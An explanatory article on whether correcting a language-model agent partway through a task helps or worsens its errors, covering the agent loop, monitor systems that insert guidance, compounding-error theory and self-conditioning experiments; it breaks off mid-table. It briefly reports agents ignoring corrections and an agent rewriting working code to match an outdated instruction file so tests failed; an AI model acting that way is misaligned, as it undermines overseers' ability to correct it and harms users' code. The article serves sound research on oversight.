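# When Correcting an AI Agent Partway Through a Task Makes Its Errors Worse

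## What a correction changes in a running agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task through a series of actions. It opens files, runs commands, searches the web or fills in forms, reads what comes back, and picks its next action. Programmers are among the heaviest users of agents, and much of the evidence on how people work with them comes from coding. In about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, each request led to around 10 actions on average, and some led to more than 100, according to the company's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026).

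Someone watching an agent's run may see it go wrong well before it ends. A mid-trajectory correction is any change that a person or program outside the agent makes during a run to try to improve it. Human oversight of AI systems relies on such corrections, since people need to be able to fix the mistakes they notice. If corrections have no effect or make the agent's errors worse, better monitoring alone will not make agents safer.

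*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to log them publicly. Users of Claude Code interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next. They objected far more often once the agent had finished a turn, after roughly 46% of prompts. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan, though this makes up only 0.1% of all its actions. People seem to interrupt more with practice. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users interrupt about 5% of work steps and experienced users about 9%, although experienced users also let the agent run without approval more often.

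### The agent loop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a calendar program that puts some meetings on the wrong day. In the first 11 steps of a 30-step run, the agent reads the code, reproduces the bug in a short script, decides that the time zone conversion function is the cause, and starts rewriting it. At step 12, the developer types, "This approach looks wrong."

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles a request, and most agents follow the same pattern. A program around the model, called the harness, combines general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text. The model continues this text with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that opens a file. If it calls a tool, the harness runs the call, adds the call and its result to the end of the text, and gives the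 longer text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of a tool call.

The model's parameters don't change during a run, so anything the calendar agent has learned by step 12 is held only in the text it reads. That text is the agent's *history*, or context. The *policy* is the rule that picks the next action or word from what has happened so far; here it is the trained model. The *trajectory* is the full sequence of inputs, reasoning, actions and results in one run. The history and the trajectory are nearly the same in a short run, but they differ in a long one because a model can read only so much text at once. When a conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in, so an early instruction can be part of the trajectory but missing from the history.

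Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the loop in two lines:

a_t ∼ π(· | C_t)

C_{t+1} = C_t ⊕ (a_t, o_t)

Here C_t is the history at step t, π is the policy, a_t is the action it selects, o_t is the result of that action, and ⊕ means "add to the end". The policy draws each action with probabilities that depend on the history. So the developer's intervention at step 12 can change the history C, the outside world that produces the results o, or the computation inside π.

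A history is *off-distribution* when it is unlike those the policy was trained on, so the policy's usual accuracy may not hold. This is a matter of degree, and it varies by model. An objection at step 12 may be common in one model's training data and rare in another's. Outsiders can seldom tell from a transcript whether a history is off-distribution, because the large AI companies do not publish their training data.

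### History, world and activations

Most corrections add text to the agent's conversation history. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that a user can press a key to stop the agent at once, or type a correction while it works. A typed correction waits until any running tool calls finish, and the model reads it before its next step. A program can also add corrections. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which a second model inspects the run at fixed intervals and inserts guidance into the conversation when it detects a problem such as an endless loop.

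An added message leaves everything before it in place. When the calendar agent reads the developer's remark, it also reads eleven steps of its own work in favour of the approach the remark criticises. Codex handles even settings changes by adding a new message rather than editing an old one, partly because the system can reuse earlier computation if the beginning is unchanged. Added text also does not always shift the policy in the direction its meaning suggests. Gumaan tested six models far smaller than those in commercial agents and found that a record of a failed tool call, including the error message, made the same call more likely. Its probability among four candidate actions rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

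A correction can also remove text from the agent's context. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), one user's agent built a web page in the wrong visual style. He started a new branch from just before the building began, which kept the discussion of features but dropped the design decisions. He then told the agent to agree on a style first.

The second target is the world outside the text, including files, databases and web forms. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps separate quantities for the agent's conversation and its workspace. If the calendar developer restored the old time-zone function by hand without telling the agent, the history would still contain the agent's rewritten version, and the agent might go on reasoning about code that no longer exists. Claude Code adds a note to the conversation when a file the agent has read changes on disk. This helps, but the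 model must still work out what the change means for its plan.

*SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found user edits in 59% of the sessions in the SWE-chat data. It then tested the effect of bad edits on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with tests that check the repair. A simulator waited until the agent reached the relevant code, inserted a small wrong change and sent a message presenting it as the user's. Averaged over nine models, the share of tasks solved fell by 7.7 percentage points. The two strongest models fell by less than two points, Claude Opus 4.8 from 85.2% to 83.3% and GPT 5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%, while Qwen3-Coder dropped from 57.2% to 40.7%. Tan and colleagues made the edits wrong on purpose and checked that a known good repair would fail with the edit still in place. The experiment therefore measures how well agents cope with a mistaken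 correction, not how they respond to a sound one. Because the edit and message always came together, it also cannot separate their effects.

Changes to the world also differ in whether anyone can undo them. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it and can restore that copy, but it has no copy of a remote database or a live website. If the calendar agent had already emailed new meeting times to the participants, deleting that step from its history would only remove its record of sending the email.

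The third target is the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model reads the history and that the model uses to produce the next word. Someone with access to these numbers can add to them while the model runs, for instance to make caution more likely. The intervention itself adds no text to the history and changes no files, but whatever the model writes under its influence enters the history and stays there after the intervention ends. Ordinary users of a commercial agent cannot access activations, so this correction is available mainly to whoever runs the model.

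### Three ways the remark can turn out

The developer may be right that the time-zone function was fine and the calendar stores its dates wrongly. In that case, the agent can reread the code, restore the function and find the real fault with steps left. In one run at Meta, the agent was gathering details of a code change by hand although the user had asked for a particular review tool. The agent received inserted guidance about this, ran the tool and finished the task. Nanda and colleagues report such recoveries in 91% of 5,194 runs that received a single intervention. They counted a run as recovered if a language model judged that the flagged misbehaviour had stopped and the agent had made progress over the next 15 steps. That does not show that the code worked. Some of these agents would also have recovered without guidance, and some already had by the time it arrived. A randomised comparison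 suggests a more modest benefit, with the monitor flagging misbehaviour in 15.1% of its checks when guidance was on and 18.6% when it was off.

The agent may also carry on as before. Nanda and colleagues examined failed recoveries by hand and found that the agent had ignored the guidance in 37% of them. Baumann and colleagues describe a session in which the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite repeated corrections from the user. But ignoring a correction is a fault only when the correction is right. If the developer has misread the calendar code, the agent is right to check its diagnosis and continue.

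In the third outcome, the time-zone diagnosis was correct, but the agent drops it and spends the remaining 18 steps looking for a fault that doesn't exist. The clearest cases come from question answering. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) added a critic, a second model that predicts whether a run will fail, and let it either undo the agent's last action or add a warning. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, one model's success rate fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%. Almost all the harm came from interventions at the first two steps, where the agent already had the right answer but gave it up and began needless searches, which triggered further interventions. Step 12 of a coding task is different, and the same agents might give up a half-finished repair less readily than a quick answer.

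Coding agents can be too ready to give up working code. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), the agent Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match an outdated instruction file in 20 of 80 runs, and in 17 of those 20 the project's original tests then failed. Claude Code never rewrote code this way. The file was present from the start, so the result is more about deference to text in general than about responding to interruption. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) describes a milder case that did involve remarks during a session. GPT-6.1 Sol had finished a repair and its tests passed, but a simulated user saw an empty list of changes and asked three times for fresh evidence. The agent inspected the same unchanged files each time and ran the tests twice more. The false alarm added some steps but left the repair intact.

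### Correcting a run or choosing among finished ones

An overseer who fears the third outcome can instead have the agent do the task twice without interruption and keep the better result, so that no outside text enters either run's history. Vasudev and colleagues estimated the maximum gain on HotPotQA from this method and from undoing an agent's actions mid-run. If an overseer knew exactly which runs would fail and undid actions only in those, success would rise by 4.0 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Always choosing the better of two finished runs would raise it by 6.7 to 11.0 points. Real critics and judges achieve less than these maximums, and running the task twice doubles the compute.

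Choosing between finished runs also requires that a bad run do no harm before it ends. A developer can keep two versions of a calendar program and pick one later. But when two agents each email the participants during their runs, picking one run later doesn't undo the other's emails, so the overseer has to act during the run or accept the consequences.

### Two opposed expectations

It is reasonable to expect corrections to help. An agent that has made a mistake is working from an unusual history of false conclusions and failed attempts, and each mistake may make the next more likely. A good correction supplies what was missing and makes the run more like the competent work the model saw in training. The model may also have seen corrections in training, since those conversations can include users who object and assistants who then do better. Patel and colleagues provide some evidence that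 corrections help. They paused coding agents just before the first change to a project's source code and added to the conversation one repair plan based on the investigation so far. In one set-up, this improved the rate of solved tasks on SWE-bench Verified by 16.8%. But a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the plan, and it included a diagnosis and a proposed repair, which a correction like "This approach looks wrong" lacks.

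The opposite expectation is that even a true and well-meant correction can cause errors. Training may have included few runs in which someone objects to sound work halfway through, changes a file without saying so, or shifts the model's activations. After such an event, the policy has to continue from a history or internal state that was rare or absent in training. It then makes more errors, which enter the history and move the run further from those in training. If so, we would expect the cascade of needless searches on HotPotQA.

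Counting the failing runs that a correction rescues and the sound runs that it spoils shows whether correction helps overall, but not why it causes failures. An agent may fail because it obeyed a mistaken instruction, even if nothing in the run was unfamiliar to it. This could explain the losses in the experiment by Tan and colleagues, where 63.3% of the failed runs still contained the user's wrong code at the end. To test whether unfamiliarity does harm of its own, an experimenter has to vary only how unfamiliar a correction is to the model, while keeping its content equally true or equally false.

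## Estimating whether one error will lead to more

If the calendar agent's wrong diagnosis would only make it spend two steps rereading, the developer can let it carry on. If the diagnosis would ruin every later step, interrupting is worth some risk. *Compounding error* occurs when one mistake makes later mistakes more likely. Researchers studied it in robots and game-playing programs long before language-model agents existed.

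Their main results concern imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict what the expert did in each situation the expert met. Language models begin training in a similar way, by predicting the next word of text that people wrote. Most are then trained further by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for good results, so their training already includes some of their own mistakes. The results below fit the copying stage best.

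### How one slip can cost the rest of a run

Suppose a learner trained to imitate an expert acts alone on a task of T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert visits, the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability ε. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's expected loss can exceed the expert's by an amount on the order of εT², compared with at most εT if each error affected only its own step.

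Until its first error, the learner moves through situations that the expert also reaches, so the error rate ε applies. The chance that it has erred by any given step is at most the sum of the chances at each step so far, which is at most εT. After an error, the learner may be in a situation the expert never reached. Training gave it no guidance there, so we assume the worst case, in which it loses a full point at every remaining step. The expected loss at each step is then at most εT, so the total over T steps is at most εT².

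Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, sort the same loss by the time of the first error. That error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a learner that never finds its way back then loses T − t + 1 steps:

expected loss = Σ (T − t + 1) · ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), summed from t = 1 to T

With ε = 0.001, the sum comes to 4.9 lost steps in a run of 100 and 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. The growth slows once an early error becomes likely, because no run can lose more than all its steps.

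In some tasks, errors do grow quadratically. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. The learner is accurate when it reads correct items, but when it reads its own output, one mistake can make every later prediction wrong until a second mistake cancels the first. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem in driving. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a learner can predict the driver's actions well by repeating the previous action, but it then keeps braking once it has braked by mistake.

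### What recoverability changes

The quadratic bound assumes that one error can ruin everything after it. *Recoverability* is how little harm one wrong action does if good actions follow it. Ross and colleagues measure it with a number u, the most that one wrong action can worsen the overall result when an expert handles every later step, compared with a run in which the expert handles that step too. If the calendar agent edits the wrong function, an expert can restore the old version in a step or two, so u is small. If it emails the wrong meeting times to forty people, the expert can undo only part of the damage.

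Ross and colleagues use this number to show that the learner's loss exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. The bound follows from comparing a series of runs. The expert takes every step in the first run. In the second, the learner takes step 1 and the expert takes the rest. In the third, the learner takes steps 1 and 2, and so on until the learner does the whole task. Each run differs from the next only in who acts at one step. Their losses differ only if the learner would choose a different action from the expert at that step, which happens with probability ε on average, and then by at most u. There are T such comparisons, so the losses in the first and last runs differ by at most uTε.

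This bound is lower only if u is well below T. If a wrong action can spoil the whole remaining run, u is close to T and the bound is again on the order of εT². The meaning of ε also differs: in the quadratic bound it is the learner's error rate in the expert's situations, while here it is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, including those its own mistakes create. A policy can score very well on clean demonstrations and badly in these situations. Training methods such as DAgger therefore collect the expert's actions for situations the learner has reached.

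Spencer and colleagues use small invented tasks to show that errors can compound even when a task is forgiving. In one task, a single correct action always leads back from a bad state. A plain behaviour cloner can still incur a loss on the order of εT², because it never saw the bad state in training and so never learned that action. If recovery takes k steps, a learner trained on the situations its own actions lead to can keep the loss to the order of kTε, while a plain cloner cannot. If recovery is impossible, every method can incur a loss on the order of εT².

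So an overseer has to judge both whether the situation allows a recovery and whether this agent would carry it out. In the experiment by Vasudev and colleagues, some question-answering agents dropped a correct answer after a critic intervened. They could have returned to that answer later, but many kept searching.

### Tasks in which no learner can avoid quadratic growth

Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2020 that better training cannot remove the quadratic term in every task. They constructed tasks with a dead end, a state that the agent cannot leave and in which it earns nothing. In nearly every state, any action other than the expert's leads to the dead end. If the learner has N demonstrations of a task with |S| possible states, then at each step it has a chance of about |S|/N of meeting a state for which no demonstration shows the right action, and it has to guess. Substituting |S|/N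 for ε gives a loss of at least the order of |S|T²/N, whatever the training method.

Letting the learner question the expert during N practice runs does not help. Once the learner is in the dead end, it can learn nothing about the rest of the task from the expert's answers. It learns the most by following the expert at every step, but that only produces the N demonstrations it would have had anyway.

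The theorem concerns questions asked in training, before the learner acts alone. It does not cover an overseer who is present during the real run and can stop a wrong action before it happens. In a task with dead ends, stopping a wrong action beforehand helps much more than correcting it one step later.

Rajaraman, Han and colleagues later showed, in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), that a learner does better if it knows how each action changes the world. Its loss then grows with T^1.5 instead of T², because it can plan a route back to familiar situations. They compare this to steering a car back onto the road, which requires knowing how the car responds. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) shows that when the learner has no such route and one error can ruin the whole run, its error rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/T to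 keep the loss proportional to T. An agent given tasks twice as long would need to make half as many errors per step.

Real tasks usually include both steps where an error is recoverable and steps where it isn't. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, note that errors are often unrecoverable where risks are high, and they propose a training method that treats each step separately. The expert takes over only when the loss from the learner's intended action would exceed a threshold p. Their bound on the total loss is pT + δεT², where δ is the share of steps at which the loss from the action exceeds p. Small errors add only to the first term, even if there are many of them, and the quadratic term shrinks if serious errors are rare. The method requires an estimate of the loss from each action, which a developer overseeing work on unfamiliar code may not have.

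### When copying alone is enough

Worst-case theorems can make compounding errors look more common than they are. When Spencer and colleagues tested plain behaviour cloning on standard simulated control tasks, it often came close to the expert. With 25 demonstrations, it matched the expert's score of 500 at balancing a pole and scored 5,349 at controlling a walking robot, compared with the expert's 5,496. It did less well with a four-legged robot, scoring 3,353 to the expert's 4,186. They concluded that these popular tests were too easy to show the compounding errors that engineers had seen in self-driving cars.

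Theory later explained some of this success. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that, for discrete actions, changing only the quantity that training minimises can remove the extra penalty for long tasks, as *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) summarises their result. The quantity is log loss, which depends on how much probability the learner gave to the expert's actual choice. Language models train on it too. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives the bounds. With n demonstrations and a finite set Π of policies that the learner can represent, the loss is at most of the order of

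- T · log|Π| / n, if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation
- T · √(log|Π| / n), if the expert acts partly at random

The total reward at stake also grows with T, so the share that the learner loses need not grow at all.

This is consistent with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues. In their tasks, the expert may follow a different rule at every step, so the number of possible policies multiplies with each added step. Log|Π| then grows in proportion to T, which brings back the T² dependence. A learner that applies one rule throughout the task avoids this dependence.

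The bounds also require that Π contain the expert's policy. Often it does not, because the expert knows something the learner cannot see or follows a rule too complex for the learner's model. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that the loss from behaviour cloning rose strongly with the length of the task, while the loss from DAgger rose less. Earlier tests on similar tasks, in which the learner could represent the expert's policy, had found little such growth, so the cause is probably the mismatch between learner and expert more than a shortage of demonstrations. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that for models that predict text word by word, training on next-word prediction can, in the worst case, multiply the mismatch by a factor proportional to the length, and no efficient method can be expected to do much better. It is not yet known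 whether access to an expert would avoid this.

A coding agent probably faces such a mismatch. The programmers whose work it learned from knew their projects, colleagues and users, and little of that knowledge is in the code. Experiments with robots suggest that missing knowledge can matter more than compounding errors. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines why robots often do better when they carry out several planned actions before looking again. The usual explanation is that looking less often gives errors fewer chances to build up. On a furniture-assembly task, measures against compounding changed the best number of actions only a little. It mattered much more whether the demonstrator had relied on memory that the robot lacked. Robots that could see a long enough history did best when they looked again after every action. An agent that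 goes from bad to worse may likewise lack a fact, and supplying that fact may help more than a general warning.

Errors can also grow faster in robots, in a way that probably does not carry over to language agents. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that when actions are continuous quantities such as forces and angles, the loss can grow as fast as 2^T, and changing the learning procedure alone cannot always prevent this. Language models choose from a finite vocabulary, so the milder results for discrete actions are the closer guide.

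### Multiplying step accuracies

People often estimate an agent's reliability with a simpler calculation. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, it gets t steps in a row right with probability p^t. At 99% per step, the chance of 100 correct steps is 37%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the best-known version to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. He argued in 2023 that language models are bound to fail at long outputs because their chance of staying correct falls exponentially with every word.

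The calculation assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, even after a mistake, and that the agent never repairs an error. If accuracy falls after a mistake, an effect called self-conditioning, the estimate is too optimistic. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for this case. Each earlier error adds a little to the chance of failure, so the failure rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the rate with a clean history and c is the strength of the effect. With q and c both at 0.01, the failure rate climbs from 1% at the first step to 2.7% at the hundredth. The formula is an illustration and has not been fitted to data, and the effect needs to be measured in each model. There are signs of it in arithmetic. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that models multiplying two numbers were better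 at the last digit of the answer when given the correct earlier digits, although that digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

Accuracy can also vary because some steps are harder than others. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that only a small share of the words in a text, perhaps 5% to 10%, depend on distant context, and that the rest carry little risk of error. If each word in a 1,000-word text has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 0.004%. If only ten of those words can be wrong, the chance rises to 90%. Arbuzov and colleagues have not measured both error rates on the same task, so their argument corrects the reasoning but doesn't provide a better forecast. For the calendar agent, choosing which function to blame may carry more risk than the next ten commands combined.

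In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested how accuracy changes with input length. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list. A constant error rate per item fitted the results badly. Accuracy typically stayed close to 100% for short inputs and then fell, as it would if small internal inaccuracies built up until they crossed a threshold. These models are now old, and reversing a list is very different from repairing a program. But if agents show the same pattern, it is hard to predict from error-free ten-step tasks at what length an agent's accuracy will start to fall.

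p^t underestimates an agent's chance of success because it assumes the agent never repairs its own mistakes. A coding agent that breaks a function often sees a test fail and fixes the function. p^t estimates the chance that the agent makes no mistakes during the run, but the user only needs the program to work at the end.

### The same correction applied to two agents

A small calculation shows why self-repair matters so much to an overseer. Its numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from any experiment. Suppose an agent is always either on track or off track, and starts on track. At each step an on-track agent slips with probability s, and an off-track agent gets back with probability g. If x_t is the chance of being off track after t steps, then

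x_{t+1} = (1 − g) · x_t + s · (1 − x_t)

x_t = s/(s + g) · [1 − (1 − s − g)^t]

The expected number of steps off track in a 100-step task is the sum of x_t over those steps. With s = 0.01 and no self-repair, it is about 37, the same as for a learner that stays lost after its first error. With a self-repair rate of 0.2, it is about 4.6.

Suppose an overseer now comments throughout the run. The comments help an agent that has gone wrong, raising g by 0.03, but they also disrupt one that is doing well, raising s by 0.01.

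| Agent | Slip rate | Repair rate | Steps off track, of 100 | Chance of being on track at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-repair, left alone | 0.01 | 0 | 37 | 37% |
| No self-repair, corrected | 0.02 | 0.03 | 32 | 60% |
| Self-repair, left alone | 0.01 | 0.20 | 4.6 | 95% |
| Self-repair, corrected | 0.02 | 0.23 | 7.8 | 92% |

The same comments help the first agent but harm the second. The first agent never recovers from a slip on its own, so even a small chance that the comments help it recover outweighs the extra slips they cause. The second agent already recovers in five steps on average, and the comments shorten this only to 4.3. They also double the rate at which it slips when it is on track, which is most of the time.

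With these numbers, the comments reduce time off track over 100 steps only if the agent's own repair rate is below about 0.012. This threshold rises with the length of the run, approaching 0.03 in very long runs. It also depends on how well the overseer can tell whether the agent is off track. If the comments reached the agent only when it was off track, the slip rate would stay at 0.01. The first agent's time off track would then fall from 37 steps to 19, and the second agent's from 4.6 to 4.0. Accurate timing makes the correction safe for both, but the agent that repairs itself gains little from it.

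The model treats all off-track steps as equally bad, so it doesn't account for errors that can't be undone, such as a mistakenly sent email. It also keeps both rates fixed, although an agent may recover more easily one step after an error than thirty steps later.

Developers can measure these rates. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) did something similar for simulated control tasks, using a learned model of the environment to predict whether a policy would return to the expert's usual states within 5 or 15 steps. These predictions correlated strongly with how often the policy returned in actual runs. For a coding agent, a developer could save the conversation and workspace just after a wrong edit, restart the agent from that point several times without help, and count how often it notices and repairs the edit. The result would apply only to that model and that kind of mistake. An agent that reliably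 repairs a broken function may still fail to notice that it has misunderstood the request, because that mistake doesn't make a test fail.

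## Testing whether a model is thrown off by its own history

When an agent fails to fix a mistake, the mistake stays in its history, and the agent reads it again before every later step. Researchers have argued for about a decade over whether this makes further mistakes more likely. They first studied models that only wrote text, and later models that carried out tasks with a right answer at every step.

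### The dispute over exposure bias

During training, a language model predicts each word from the correct preceding text, even if it got earlier words wrong. When it later generates text, it has to continue from its own words, including the wrong ones. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. In theory, errors compound as they do in behaviour cloning, with one odd word making another more likely. Researchers proposed many remedies, such as scheduled sampling, which mixes the model's own words into its training text, but few of them measured how serious the problem was.

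Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, applied the theory of imitation learning to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Their expert was a copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia articles, and their learner was a small GPT-2 without it. At each word, they measured how far the learner's probabilities were from the expert's. Let ε be the average error when both models read real Wikipedia text. If the learner's own words did no harm, its total error over l words of its own writing would be lε. They measured how far the total exceeded this:

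excess error = (total error on own text − lε) / lε

GPT-2 continued 20,000 openings to lengths of up to 512 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its total error grew almost with the square of the length. The total exceeded lε by 61% when the model always picked the most likely next word, and by 39% when it picked at random according to its own probabilities. The model and ε were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the histories that each method produced. Always picking the most likely word tended to produce loops, such as one repeated sentence about a naval blockade. Even with this method, the total error was only about 1.6 times lε, whereas the quadratic bound allows hundreds of times lε for a text of this length.

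He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reported more reassuring results in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*. They trained a model on Wikipedia, had it continue either real article text or text it had written itself, and scored the next 20 words. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations should have been much better after real text. But real text improved the automatic quality scores by about 1% at most and the next-word predictions by about 2%. Neither gain grew much as the preceding text lengthened from 20 to 100 words. With 60 words of preceding text, human raters gave the continuations 3.61 out of 5 after real text and 3.59 after the model's own.

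He and colleagues also shuffled the words of the real text. This did more harm, lowering one quality score by 6% after 20 shuffled words and by 11% after 100. But the loss shrank as the model wrote further past the shuffled words. They suggested that this ability to recover offsets exposure bias and keeps errors from building up.

Several differences could explain why the two groups disagree. Arora and colleagues followed texts up to five times as long, and found the most harm with a method of picking words that He and colleagues did not use. Arora and colleagues also counted every departure from what the expert would have written next. He and colleagues' quality scores compared a continuation with real text in general, so a fluent passage could score well even if it contradicted what came before. As He and colleagues point out, a model that ignored its history altogether would pass their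 test.

Neither group measured whether the text was true or useful. Suppose the calendar agent blames the wrong function and then writes fluent code to replace it. The agent would score well on a measure of fluency, as if it had recovered, even though all the new code is based on the mistake. To find out whether an agent's errors lead to more errors, an overseer needs a task in which each step has a right answer.

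### Replacing the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed such a task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user sends one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. In the main experiment the model has to answer without writing out any reasoning.

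All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first seven models tested, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, half of its runs would have lasted 69 turns without a mistake.

A turn counts as correct if the model changes the total by the right amount, even if the total was already wrong. For example, if the model's last answer was 60 when it should have been 57, and the next word is worth −32, then 28 is correct. An old mistake therefore doesn't by itself make later turns wrong, and accuracy falls only if the model makes new mistakes.

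The two remaining explanations were that the history was getting longer and that it was filling up with errors. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones in the same format and chose what share would be wrong. If all the past answers are right, any fall in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 comes from the length of the history. Any further fall when more of the answers are wrong, at the same length, comes from the errors.

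After a fully correct history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, but larger models lost less accuracy, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect. When the history contained more errors, accuracy at turn 100 was lower, even in the largest models. Greater size largely solved the problem of length, at least up to 100 turns, but it did not remove *self-conditioning*, a model's tendency to make more errors when its history contains its own earlier errors.

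Self-conditioning may have a different cause from exposure bias, which is usually explained as a model failing because its history is unfamiliar. Sinha and colleagues suggest that in their task, the model continues the pattern in front of it. A list of sums with many wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer, so a model trained to predict likely text may produce one, and a better predictor would be no safer. If unfamiliarity is the problem, an overseer can phrase a correction in a way the model has often seen in training, but this will not help much if the problem is the record of errors and that record remains.

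### Thinking models and self-checking

Thinking models are trained with rewards to reason at length before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest that training for correct results may make the models less likely to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that the researchers removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

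Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma 3 models still did worse after histories with more errors, although this test provides weaker evidence because the experimenters had to make up the earlier reasoning as well as the answers.

The researchers also told models to check the previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before each new turn. The Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context windows, and their accuracy then collapsed sooner than without them. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the checks.

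A running sum is unlike an agent's usual work, so Sinha and colleagues also read through annotated failures on three agent benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These are rough estimates, because an agent that repeats a failed search may be influenced by its earlier mistakes or may have no better idea.

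### Running the test on another agent

A developer who can edit an agent's conversation history can copy the experiment:

1. Choose a task with many small steps and a known answer to each, such as converting 100 meeting times from one time zone to another.
2. Write out the first 99 questions and answers in the agent's usual format. Make versions in which 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the answers are wrong, all of the same length.
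3. Ask the hundredth question after each version, and repeat this with about 100 different sets of questions.
4. Compare accuracy on the first question with accuracy on the hundredth after a fully correct history. The difference is the effect of length.
5. Compare accuracy on the hundredth question after correct and incorrect histories. The difference is the effect of the errors.

The best wrong answers to use are ones the agent has really given in other runs. Invented answers may be unlike anything it would write, and their strangeness could then cause a fall in accuracy. The last question should differ from the earlier ones, because otherwise the agent can fail just by copying an old answer. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) uses a very small version of this design, writing a Yes or No into the model's previous turn and measuring how the odds of a Yes change on a different question.

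### Wrong answers to the same question

An agent often returns to a problem it has already got wrong. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues studied this case by asking a model a multiple-choice question that it appeared to have answered wrongly before. The user asked again without objecting. The researchers tested three small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on six sets of questions. Average accuracy fell by 10–42% after one earlier mistake and by 24–62% after five, depending on the model.

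When wrong answers in a model's history throw it off, the evidence fits pattern-copying better than general confusion. Nam and colleagues gave seven small models difficult science questions with four options, after a history that contained the same wrong answer five times. Between 65% and 94% of the models' wrong answers matched it. About a third would have matched if the history had no influence, because the experimenters picked the repeated answer at random from the three wrong options. How well a model did on a question by itself was also a poor predictor of how well it did after seeing the wrong answer. Gumaan likewise found that a record of a failed tool call made the same call more likely.

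Larger commercial models were affected too. The accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 36% on coding problems when the history contained five wrong answers, and by 37% on geometry problems when it contained their own past mistakes. The coding figure applies to hard cases, because Nam and colleagues chose problems that each model had failed on its first attempt. The five wrong answers were also identical, which is a stronger pattern than most agents leave behind. A coding agent that fails five times has usually tried at least a few different approaches and seen error messages in between.

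Thinking gives less protection when the old mistake is in an attempt at the same problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. Most of the open-weight models scored 10–20 percentage points lower on competition mathematics. The table shows the results on 13 of the harder problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition.

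| Model | Correct with no earlier solution | With one wrong solution | With two wrong solutions |
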